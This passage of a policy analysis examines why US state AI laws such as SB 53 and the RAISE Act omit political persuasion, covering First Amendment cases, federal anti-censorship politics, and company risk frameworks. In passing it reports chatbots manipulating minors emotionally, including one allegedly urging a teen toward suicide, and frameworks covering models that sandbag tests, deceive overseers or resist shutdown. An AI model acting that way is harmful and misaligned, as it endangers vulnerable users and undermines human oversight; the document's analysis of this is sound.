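Oregon's law requires companies to keep chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. California's law has no comparable bans on manipulative engagement, as Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) points out.

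These definitions do not mention the user's opinions. A chatbot that tells a lonely 15-year-old it will be heartbroken if she logs off is probably using a manipulative engagement technique. Persuading her that the last election was stolen probably wouldn't count, unless the chatbot used the subject to deepen the relationship. Defining manipulation by method avoids some of the viewpoint problems that defeated California's election deepfake law, but a court could still find that the state is singling out messages of affection.

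Washington and Oregon are in the Ninth Circuit, so their legislators faced the same precedents as California's. Oregon's governor signed the state's law on March 31, 2026 (Gluck 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*), the same day the Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar*, the counseling case.

As of early December 2026, no company or trade group appears to have challenged a companion-chatbot law in court. The lack of lawsuits is weak evidence that the laws are constitutional, because Oregon's and Washington's are not yet in force and a chatbot company might hesitate to sue over rules that parents whose teenagers had died campaigned for.

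Courts have blocked state laws on related subjects. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law that barred social media platforms from using designs, algorithms or features they knew could cause certain harms. The judge thought it probably prohibited too much protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). Two months later another judge blocked Virginia's daily time limits for minors on social media, even though the state had a legitimate interest in protecting children (DLA Piper's *Virginia's Social Media Time-Limit Law for Minors Blocked* (2026)).

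### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The argument that the First Amendment threatens these laws assumes that it protects what a chatbot writes. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando declined to assume this in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. She alleged that a chatbot encouraged her son, Sewell Setzer III, to "come home" to it seconds before he killed himself. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's words were speech that users had a right to receive. It compared the app to other expressive media such as video games.

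Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights. But she said it had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech, and that she was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that they were. Courts protect video games because the games communicate ideas, so the company had to show that its chatbots' output was expressive in the same way, not just that chatbots resemble games.

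She also allowed Garcia to pursue product-liability claims insofar as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. That distinction would help defend Washington's rule on engagement techniques. It would be less helpful for a rule on political manipulation, where the harm comes from the ideas or from the way a chatbot argues for them.

Conway left the central question open, and a trial judge's ruling at such an early stage does not bind other courts. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court could consider the issue. xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification law could have produced a ruling on AI-generated images, but the trial judge refused to block the law mainly because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

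There are good arguments for and against treating a chatbot's replies as protected speech. A language model has no beliefs to express, and nobody at the company chooses its replies one by one. But developers train models to answer in particular ways, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression. Users also have an interest in hearing the replies. If someone asks a chatbot to make the case against a tax and a state suppresses the answer, the state is interfering with political debate whether or not the chatbot has any rights.

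Even if courts eventually hold that a chatbot's output is not speech, the reports that SB 53 requires would still be the company's own speech. *Garcia* would mainly help a state that wanted to restrict the chatbot.

More rulings may come soon. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, and many of their claims resemble those Meta settled in August, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had already sued the company. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects lawmakers to learn from Florida's complaint which chatbot behavior to prohibit, whether or not the state wins.

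### Which manipulation gets named

The Texas and companion-chatbot laws name manipulation that leads toward self-harm or crime, or that exploits a child's feelings, but none names attempts to change adults' political views.

| Law | Whom it protects | Influence it addresses | Nearest First Amendment exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149 | Everyone | Encouraging self-harm, harm to others or crime | Incitement and speech integral to crime, but neither fits self-harm well |
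| California SB 243 | All users, with extra duties toward minors | Content that encourages suicide or self-harm | None that clearly applies |
| Washington HB 2225 | Minors | Techniques that create or prolong an emotional relationship | Fraud, for some requests for money |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Minors | Simulated romantic interest or emotional dependence | None that clearly applies |

The exceptions to free-speech protection explain only part of this pattern. Texas's clause on crime comes close to the exception for incitement, and Washington's rule on requests for money comes close to the one for fraud. But a chatbot that pretends to be a teenager's girlfriend is not inciting or defrauding anyone. If legislators had covered only speech that the First Amendment clearly doesn't protect, they would have left out much of what they were trying to stop.

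Free-speech concerns seem to have influenced how these states worded their laws more than whether they addressed manipulation. California narrowed its reports, Washington wrote about techniques, and Texas required intent and included a free-speech clause. That clause was already in Capriglione's first bill, which also had a ban broad enough to cover political manipulation of adults if it was likely to cause significant harm. He evidently thought a law could protect free speech and still address manipulation.

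Lobbying explains some of the limits on these laws. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to exempt some of their key products from state chatbot rules. TechNet's objection about Gemini had the same purpose, and pressure from industry and free-market groups helped defeat the first Texas bill. But lobbying doesn't explain well why the laws leave out political persuasion. Washington and Oregon passed rules against prolonging emotional relationships, which threaten a companion app's revenue far more directly than a rule on political persuasion would.

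Public concern fits the pattern best. The chatbot laws followed the deaths of teenagers whose parents told legislators and reporters what had happened. McQue's article features Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Conservative states acted as well as liberal ones. Idaho and Nebraska had enacted chatbot laws by the spring of 2026, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).

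Election deepfakes fit this explanation too. Legislators regulated them despite the obvious First Amendment risk, and the public had seen examples such as the fake Biden robocalls. Political persuasion by chatbot had no comparable scandal in 2025. The covert Reddit experiment came closest, but it had no victim whose parents could testify at a hearing. First Amendment concerns would also give legislators a reason to avoid the subject, so its absence from the laws does little to show which explanation is right.

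SB 53 also has no clause on AI that encourages people to commit violence or kill themselves, and the pattern explains this gap less well. States were most willing to name this kind of manipulation, and Texas had put it in a statute 16 days before Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill. He could have added a version limited to mass casualties, with much less legal and political risk than a clause on political manipulation.

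## The federal campaign against "censorship" and state AI laws

Even when a clause would survive in court, legislators sometimes leave it out because of what opponents would say about it. In 2025, opponents could have called a persuasion clause censorship. President Donald Trump had made fighting censorship federal policy in an order he signed on his first day back in office, and by the end of the year his administration was making a similar complaint about state AI laws.

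### The complaint about "misinformation"

Conservatives who make this complaint argue that federal officials labeled lawful opinions "misinformation" and pressed social media companies to remove them, and that this mostly harmed people on the right. Because the companies removed the posts, users could not easily see the government's role or challenge it in court.

They can point to cases where the label was applied too soon. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that claimed the COVID-19 virus was man-made. It stopped in late May, as President Biden ordered intelligence agencies to reexamine the virus's origins, including the possibility raised in the removed posts.

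The House Republican Policy Committee, summarizing a congressional report, writes that Facebook, YouTube and Amazon changed their moderation policies as a direct result of pressure from the Biden administration, and that the Surgeon General tried to remove "true information about side effects". If the second claim is accurate, officials objected to some posts because of what readers might do next, whether or not the posts were false. A law about persuasion would raise a similar issue, because it would also deal with the effect of words on people, including the effect of true statements.

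Defenders of the officials answer that talking to a company is not coercing it. A health official who sees a rumor that a vaccine contains microchips can tell Facebook that it is false, and Facebook can still leave the post up. Research on falsehoods is even further from coercion, because a university team that tracks a rumor and publishes its findings doesn't remove any posts, and its report is protected speech. Critics respond that some researchers also flagged posts for platforms to review, and that some had federal grants.

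Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote to the House Judiciary Committee in August 2024 that senior officials had repeatedly pressured his company over COVID-19 posts, including humor and satire, and that the pressure was wrong. But he also wrote that the company had made the final decisions itself.

The defenders' reply would not have helped Wiener or Bores much. An official who calls Facebook can claim to have only made a request, but a state cannot claim that when it fines companies for not publishing a required report on persuasion.

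### What the Supreme Court left undecided

The dispute over social media reached the Supreme Court in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had sued federal officials over the removal of posts on subjects such as COVID-19 and the 2020 election. In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana barred much of the government's contact with platforms. An appeals court narrowed the order but agreed that some officials had probably violated the First Amendment.

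On June 26, 2024, the Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue because they had not shown that particular officials had caused the removals or were likely to cause more. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts, and had restricted some of this material before the officials contacted them.

The majority therefore did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, thought that at least one plaintiff had standing and that officials had probably violated her rights.

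Politicians on both sides have read more into the ruling than it contains. The House Republican Policy Committee's summary says the Court "declined to take action against the Biden Administration" for its role in censorship. The summary is right about the outcome but assumes that the administration had such a role. The majority did not examine that question, and its ruling did not clear the officials either.

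Four weeks earlier, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the Court had addressed coercion itself, holding unanimously that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not threaten them in order to punish or suppress someone else's speech. The association had plausibly accused Maria Vullo, then head of New York's Department of Financial Services, of threatening insurers that did business with it.

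The office that will administer the RAISE Act belongs to the same department. If the act covered persuasion, the department's staff would oversee companies' accounts of how their models influence political opinion, which would be an obvious concern for critics.

### From social media to AI

Republicans in Congress were applying the censorship complaint to AI by February 2024, the month SB 1047 was introduced. That month, House Judiciary Committee staff accused the National Science Foundation of funding automated tools to censor online speech, and the committee's subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government held a hearing. The committee's later report on AI relied on Greg Lukianoff's testimony before the House Judiciary Committee (2024). Lukianoff leads the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a nonpartisan free-speech group, so Republican politicians were not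 the only people taking the subject seriously.

The committee published that report in December 2024. According to *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (Office of Rep. Harriet Hageman, 2026), the report found that the Biden administration was funding AI censorship tools and coercing developers to suppress content, and that some policymakers wanted to import the European Union's AI regulations. In March 2025, eight days after Bores introduced the RAISE Act, committee chairman Jim Jordan wrote to 16 technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. He asked for any communications with the Biden administration about censoring lawful speech in AI products.

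A Senate Commerce Committee report warned that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" were turning from social media to AI. It advised members considering new AI rules or agencies to remember the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which Congress had created with bipartisan support to protect national security. The report said the Biden administration had turned it into "an unaccountable censorship agency".

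This version of the complaint could apply even to a safety law with no persuasion clause. The fear is that officials who start by regulating AI risks such as nerve agents will go on to regulate opinions. A closed list of weapons, crimes and cyberattacks can reassure people with this fear, while an open-ended category of grave threats, like the one in SB 1047, is likely to alarm them. Political caution could therefore plausibly have shaped SB 53, though nothing in the bill's record shows that it did.

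In his January 2025 order, *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump wrote that the previous administration had infringed Americans' rights "under the guise of" fighting misinformation. He barred federal employees from helping to abridge speech unconstitutionally and told the attorney general to investigate the federal government's conduct over the preceding four years.

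The Free Speech Center, which publishes an encyclopedia of the First Amendment, calls this one of Trump's "more puzzling" orders. It is odd partly because the Constitution already forbade what it forbids. The order also restrained only the federal government, so California and New York could still name any risk in their AI laws. However, it did make people in Washington suspicious of the word "misinformation."

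### The AI Action Plan

Six months later the administration set out to remove the word "misinformation" from the government's guidance on AI risks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework for companies. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the plan that the White House released on July 23, 2025, directs NIST to revise this framework and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

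In a 2024 supplement on generative AI, NIST had listed "information integrity" among twelve risks and discussed disinformation campaigns. The Action Plan's instruction shows that federal officials ordered language on a subject close to persuasion removed from an AI risk document for openly political reasons. If there were a similar written order from California officials, the political explanation for SB 53's list would be easy to accept.

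The plan also complicates that explanation, because the White House was itself worried about AI's influence on opinion. The plan calls for the government to buy language models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and for a NIST center to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. Neither measure would have much purpose if a model's slant could not affect its users.

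In the summer of 2025, a drafter who wanted Republican votes could still have proposed a clause on models that secretly push users toward a political position. The clause would have been hard to defend in court, but it could have avoided the word "misinformation", and some conservatives might have liked it, since Texas Republicans had just tried to ban political viewpoint discrimination by AI. Fear of being accused of censorship therefore better explains why SB 53 doesn't mention "misinformation" than why it doesn't cover manipulation.

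The plan appeared 15 days after Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill, and about six weeks before his last amendments. It also contained a threat to states, because agencies that hand out AI-related money were to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate". The plan added that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. Wiener's September cuts are poor evidence that he was responding to the plan, since they followed requests that trade groups had made before it came out, though a California legislator could have read it as a reason to keep the bill modest.

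### The December order on state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, more than two months after Newsom signed SB 53, Trump directly addressed state AI laws in an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He complained of 50 different sets of rules and of state laws that reach beyond state borders. He also argued that states were forcing companies to "embed ideological bias" in their models. His example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might make a model give false results to avoid treating protected groups differently.

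The order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. The list had to include, at a minimum, laws that require models "to alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel developers to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment.

A persuasion clause could have drawn objections under both tests. The model described earlier, for example, turns users against rent control with accurate but one-sided arguments. If required to reduce that effect, its developer might change how the model presented true facts, which the administration could describe as altering truthful outputs. The developer would also have to publish a report on the subject, which is compelled disclosure.

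As written, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are vulnerable mainly under the disclosure test. Read literally, "truthful outputs" also includes an accurate recipe for a nerve agent, though the Justice Department presumably would not want to defend that kind of output.

The order put several kinds of pressure on states:

- States with laws on the Commerce list would lose access to some of the remaining money from a federal broadband program.
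- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws, meaning that it would displace them.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, was to explain when that ban overrides state laws requiring changes to truthful outputs.

The FTC's task rests on the theory that a company deceives its customers if it makes a model's answers less truthful to satisfy a state. State law would then require something that federal law prohibits. But an executive order cannot displace a state law by itself. Only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress has given it, can do that, and a court need not defer to an agency's policy statement.

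Trump also asked his advisers to draft a national law that would override conflicting state laws, but told them to exempt lawful child-safety rules. The states' companion-chatbot acts, at least where they protect minors, were therefore politically safer than a law about adults' opinions would have been.

### What federal agencies did in 2026

Most of the deadlines passed without results. Andy Jung of the advocacy group TechFreedom reviewed the agencies' progress in a June commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, WLF (2026). The Justice Department set up its task force on January 9. Commerce was due to publish its list by March 11 but had not done so by June 22. The FCC was also waiting, because its deadline depended on that list. The FTC missed its deadline too, though it said in April that its statement would come "very soon".

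The administration's first court victory concerned Colorado's AI law. xAI, which was already fighting California over training data, sued Colorado on April 9. According to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026), the company argued that an AI model is itself a form of expression. The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. Colorado's attorney general agreed that day to pause enforcement of the law, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. Colorado legislators then moved to replace the law with a narrower one.

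The Justice Department alleged that Colorado had violated the Equal Protection Clause, which forbids states to deny people the equal protection of the laws. It did not base its case on speech. It objected that the law made companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups but exempted some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, did use the order's language about speech in a post on X. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI models "should not be required to alter truthful output to comply with DEI".

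It is uncertain whether the new task force was behind the case. The WLF commentary credits it with the win, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's press statement did not mention the task force. The firm also thought it unclear which state would be next.

### Whether the frontier laws were targets

Trump's December order named only one state AI law, Colorado's. In a letter on February 19, 2026, two Republican members of Congress, Evans (2026) of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, asked the commerce secretary to put the RAISE Act on the list.

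They mentioned in their letter that Commerce was supposed to consider the First Amendment, but they did not use the amendment against the RAISE Act. They argued that the act would slow innovation and raise concerns under the Commerce Clause, the source of limits on a state's power to burden trade with other states, by making New York "another de facto national regulator". They also objected to mandatory annual audits, although legislators had dropped those before the bill passed in June 2025.

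Evans and Langworthy did not mention SB 53, but they were writing about their home states, so the omission does not mean that they approved of the law. Sacks had attacked the push for state AI rules in October 2025, about two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. He accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to shape regulation in its own favor, but did not accuse it of censorship.

The best evidence that the administration saw a frontier law in cultural terms comes from *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a report for the Institute for Family Studies. Hayden writes that the administration defended its plans by warning of "woke" state laws, and gives Colorado's act and the RAISE Act as examples. The label does not fit the RAISE Act well, since that law's list covers weapons, crimes and escaped models. If Hayden is right that the administration meant New York's law, leaving out persuasion did not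 protect it from being attacked as "woke".

### Preemption bills and their speech clauses

Congress had first considered blocking state AI laws while both bills were being drafted. In June 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to add a moratorium on such laws to a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, a week before Wiener expanded SB 53. Wiener therefore had reason to think Congress might override him, although the usual complaint about state AI laws concerned 50 conflicting sets of rules rather than speech.

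In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its AI policy recommendations, which AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) reproduces. In the section on censorship, the White House recommends that Congress stop the federal government from coercing AI providers to "ban, compel, or alter content" for partisan or ideological reasons, and that it give Americans a way to seek redress. Nothing in that section restricts the states.

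The section on preemption would reach SB 53 without any argument about speech. It recommends that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", but would keep general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud.

Members of Congress took up these ideas in different ways.

| Proposal | What it would do about speech or disclosure | What it would do to state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
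| White House framework, March 2026 | Stop federal agencies from coercing AI providers over content | Bar states from regulating AI development |
| Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Repeal Section 230 | Preempt state laws that conflict with it |
| Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks | Bar state laws aimed at model development for three years |
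| Hageman's bill, June 2026 | Let citizens sue federal employees who press AI providers to suppress or distort viewpoints | Aimed at federal employees, not states |

Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, largely followed the White House's priorities, but the law firm Alston & Bird lists the repeal of Section 230 among the differences. Without Section 230, platforms could face more lawsuits over what users post. That would give them a reason to remove more posts, contrary to the aim of a campaign against censorship.

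Supporters of Hageman's bill understand pressure so broadly that the bill covers a federal employee who merely "encourages" an AI provider to suppress an output because of its viewpoint. But the Court in *Vullo* left officials free to persuade. If a state adopted Hageman's rule, a persuasion clause would be almost impossible to administer, because even a regulator's friendly suggestion about a model's political answers could lead to a lawsuit.

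The draft bill from Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, came closest to SB 53. It would require large developers to deal with "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Its bar on state laws would exempt rules about the deployment and use of AI. Under that wording, a state rule about how a released chatbot influences its users might survive, but parts of SB 53 would not.

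A House commission on AI soon said the draft could not serve as the basis for "productive dialogue", and the commission's Democratic co-chair, Valerie Foushee, denounced all efforts to preempt the states. Anthropic wanted any preemption to be interpreted narrowly. According to the WLF commentary, the disagreement was about state power.

By October, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, also had a framework for frontier AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that a federal framework would help consumers and companies only if it replaced the patchwork of state rules.

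### Did fear of the charge shape the state lists?

SB 1047's list already left out persuasion in February 2024, before *Murthy* and all the federal orders described here, so none of them can have caused the original omission.

The controversy behind them is older, though. In April 2022 the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board. Republicans compared it to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *1984*, and the department paused it within three weeks and abolished it that August. Anyone drafting an AI bill in early 2024 could have remembered the backlash and the board's abolition.

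California's Democrats don't seem to have drawn that lesson. Newsom signed AB 587, which made platforms report on disinformation, the month after the board was abolished. He signed the election deepfake laws two years later, and New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act also covered disinformation. It would be strange if politicians who were willing to be accused of censorship over all these laws had left persuasion out of SB 53 because they feared the same accusation.

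They also did not need Republican votes, since Democrats controlled both states' legislatures. Bipartisan support might still have helped protect the laws from a Republican Congress. But at least five senators who had backed the early whistleblower version of SB 53 opposed the final one, so if Wiener left persuasion out to keep Republican support, he did not keep much of it.

New York is a better test of federal pressure because Hochul finished her rewrite under it. Trump issued the December order eight days before she signed the original bill, and the White House framework appeared a week before she signed the amendment. She went ahead anyway, as Pritzker did in Illinois that July. Around the same time, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warnings.

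The governors of California and New York accepted the risk that Washington would attack their laws as compelled disclosure. They could still have been unwilling to add to that risk for a clause on persuasion. But the federal campaign looks too weak to explain much of why the laws leave persuasion out. By June 2026 it had produced one court victory, over a law about discrimination, and had not produced a list of state laws.

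Industry's acceptance may have mattered more. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares frontier AI rules through June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored companies' existing practices became law. A drafter who based a bill on those practices would have had little reason to think about censorship.

In the statements, analyses and letters cited so far, no sponsor, legislative committee, trade group, governor or adviser says that persuasion was left out for fear of a censorship charge or to keep Republican support. Someone may have said so in an interview or a private email.

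The sponsors' silence is weak evidence, because a senator who dropped persuasion for fear of being called a censor would not want to raise the subject. Only a record from the drafting process, such as a deleted clause or an aide's memo, could settle the question.

In September 2025, seven weeks after the White House told NIST to delete the word "misinformation," the Assembly staff who analyzed SB 53 still put propaganda and misinformation first in their account of misuse. They were evidently not worried about how it would look. But staff do not face voters, and their analysis is not part of the law, so a cautious politician might well have been happy to leave propaganda in the analysis and out of the legislative findings.

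Neither law had a persuasion clause for opponents to attack. The fights over altered political media in Texas and Montana suggest that someone would probably have called such a clause censorship, but they do not show that Wiener or Bores expected the charge or would have minded it.

WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) notes that many people called the November elections a "blue tidal wave" at the federal and state levels, and the firm expects more congressional oversight of AI in the coming year. Trump will still control the Justice Department, but Republicans will no longer run the committees that investigated AI "censorship". If state legislators start naming persuasion in AI legislation in 2027 while the case law stays the same, political caution will look like a better explanation than it does now for why the earlier laws omitted it.

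## Risk lists outside the First Amendment's reach: AI companies and the European Union

The First Amendment does not restrict AI companies or the European Union, so if fear of free-speech law kept persuasion off the states' risk lists, persuasion should appear more often on theirs. It does appear on some of them, but OpenAI removed it from its list in April 2025, while California legislators were considering SB 53.

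### OpenAI removes persuasion

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, a policy on testing models for catastrophic risks, in December 2023. In a February 2025 progress report, OpenAI (2025) still listed persuasion among the categories it evaluated, along with cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The framework's highest level of persuasion risk, "critical", meant a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*).

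The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. A lower tier of "research categories" covers risks that OpenAI wants to study but does not yet track, such as nuclear weapons and models that deliberately underperform on tests. Neither tier includes persuasion.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already possible with the tools of 2021), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criteria they fail. They probably fail on severity, because OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, a far higher bar than SB 53's. They may also fail the last criterion,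 since false beliefs usually spread gradually and other people can try to correct them. OpenAI is very unlikely to have meant that persuasion can't be measured, because it had been evaluating its models for it.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also says that the company deals with persuasion through limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of covert influence operations, and the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In the framework itself, OpenAI argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Its examples included state bills on content provenance (records of where an image or video came from).

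None of these reasons concerns free speech. They are closer to two of the rival explanations for SB 53's list: that persuasion does not cause the kind of harm the list is meant to cover, and that other rules already deal with it.

OpenAI's stated reasons may not be its real ones. It dropped persuasion less than three months after President Trump's order against federal censorship, and may have wanted to keep political speech out of its main safety policy. But the same document restated OpenAI's ban on using its products to manipulate political views. A company trying to avoid the subject would probably have left the ban out.

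Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out OpenAI's removal of persuasion. Mowshowitz agreed that society has to deal with much of the problem, but didn't think this excused OpenAI from preparing for it. He has a point about the lower tier of research categories, because OpenAI kept nuclear weapons there even though they also failed to meet the tracking criteria.

Some deceptive speech stayed in the framework. One research category, long-range autonomy, includes "successful social engineering attacks", in which a model tricks people into helping it. Another category covers models that deceive the people or systems overseeing them. SB 53 has similar provisions on theft by false pretense and on models that deceive their developers. Both the framework and SB 53 cover deception that helps a model commit another listed harm, but leave out attempts to change what the public believes.

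California did not copy this omission from OpenAI. SB 53 already had a closed list without persuasion when a Senate committee considered it on April 8, a week before OpenAI's update. Wiener's SB 1047 had also left persuasion out in February 2024, two months after OpenAI included it in a list. Those two lists otherwise had much in common, including weapons, cyberattacks and models acting on their own. Wiener's drafters may have seen persuasion on OpenAI's list and decided against it, but there is no record of such a decision, and they may have started from another document.

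In May 2026 OpenAI returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on harmful manipulation. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the framework explains how the company's practices align with legal requirements including SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. The section is probably there because of the European code, which calls for an assessment of manipulation, while SB 53 does not.

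OpenAI still manages the most serious risks under its Preparedness Framework. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met that threshold. Neither account suggests that OpenAI will return persuasion to the framework.

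### Google DeepMind adds manipulation

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, instead added "harmful manipulation" to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework on September 22, 2025. The category covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes contexts, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

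This definition depends on the size of the effect and the setting. It does not single out any opinion or require the model to lie, so a model that changed people's behavior with accurate but one-sided arguments might qualify. Manipulation is one of the framework's "critical capability levels", the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. DeepMind does not quantify that harm in deaths or dollars.

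By March 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) was calling the manipulation level "exploratory". In the tests it described, researchers measure people's attitudes, randomly assign them to a conversation with a model or to a comparison group without AI, and then measure their attitudes again, along with their behavior. Only some of the models have explicit instructions to steer the person. The company wants to know both how well manipulation works and how readily a model attempts it.

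The version that DeepMind published on April 17, 2026, still listed harmful manipulation. According to the newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it falls under misuse, along with weapons and cyberattacks.

Anthropic did not set a threshold for persuasion. In a footnote to the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models but wrote that the capability was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. Anthropic was free to list any risk it chose, and the reason it gave for leaving out persuasion was thin evidence. Its policy was one of twelve that the AI evaluation group METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

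DeepMind's change came nine days after the California Legislature's final vote on SB 53. From mid-April until DeepMind's change, none of these three companies tracked persuasion in its main safety framework. During those months, New York passed its original RAISE Act, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to make companies publish frameworks much like the ones they already had. A legislator who wanted to write existing practice into law would have found no persuasion threshold to copy. This may help explain why nobody added one that summer, though it can't explain the 2024 list.

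### The European Union's list

Under the European Union's code of practice, developers of the most capable models should assess four specified risks. Three roughly match SB 53's list: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The fourth is harmful manipulation. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

The European list matches what the free-speech explanation predicts. Experts on two continents wrote similar lists within months of each other, and the main item missing from the American one concerns speech. But the two systems differ in other ways. EU law defines systemic risk to include serious effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, and it sets no minimum number of deaths, so election corruption by a model would count even if nobody was hurt.

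| List | How large the harm must be | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or death or severe harm to many people | Listed |
| SB 1047, February 2024 | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage, or a comparable threat | Not named |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Removed |
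| EU code, July 2025 | Serious, with no fixed number | Listed |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Severe, with no fixed number | Listed |
| SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Not named |

Five of these six lists fit the threshold explanation. Lists with a casualty threshold leave persuasion out, and lists without one include it. The exception is OpenAI's first framework, which has a casualty threshold but includes persuasion, evidently because OpenAI thought a sufficiently persuasive model could cause a catastrophe of that size. Six lists are a small sample, and they aren't independent, because the people who wrote them read one another's work.

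The free-speech explanation fits the evidence less well. DeepMind and OpenAI are both American-owned, yet in September 2025 they disagreed about manipulation. OpenAI's decision shows that people can leave persuasion off a list of catastrophes without any constitutional pressure. It does not show that legislators felt no such pressure, since they could have shared OpenAI's reasons and also had legal concerns.

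### What researchers knew in 2025

Anthropic's footnote suggests that the science was too immature. That view was reasonable in 2024 but was becoming less so as legislators finished SB 53.

Early studies found that AI was, on average, about as persuasive as people. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a 2025 analysis of seven studies that reached the same result, although the individual findings varied widely. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, from May 2025, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) asked whether a campaign could win over voters more cheaply with chatbots than by ordinary methods. They pointed out that a message has to reach voters before it can persuade them, a step most experiments skip by paying people to read the message.

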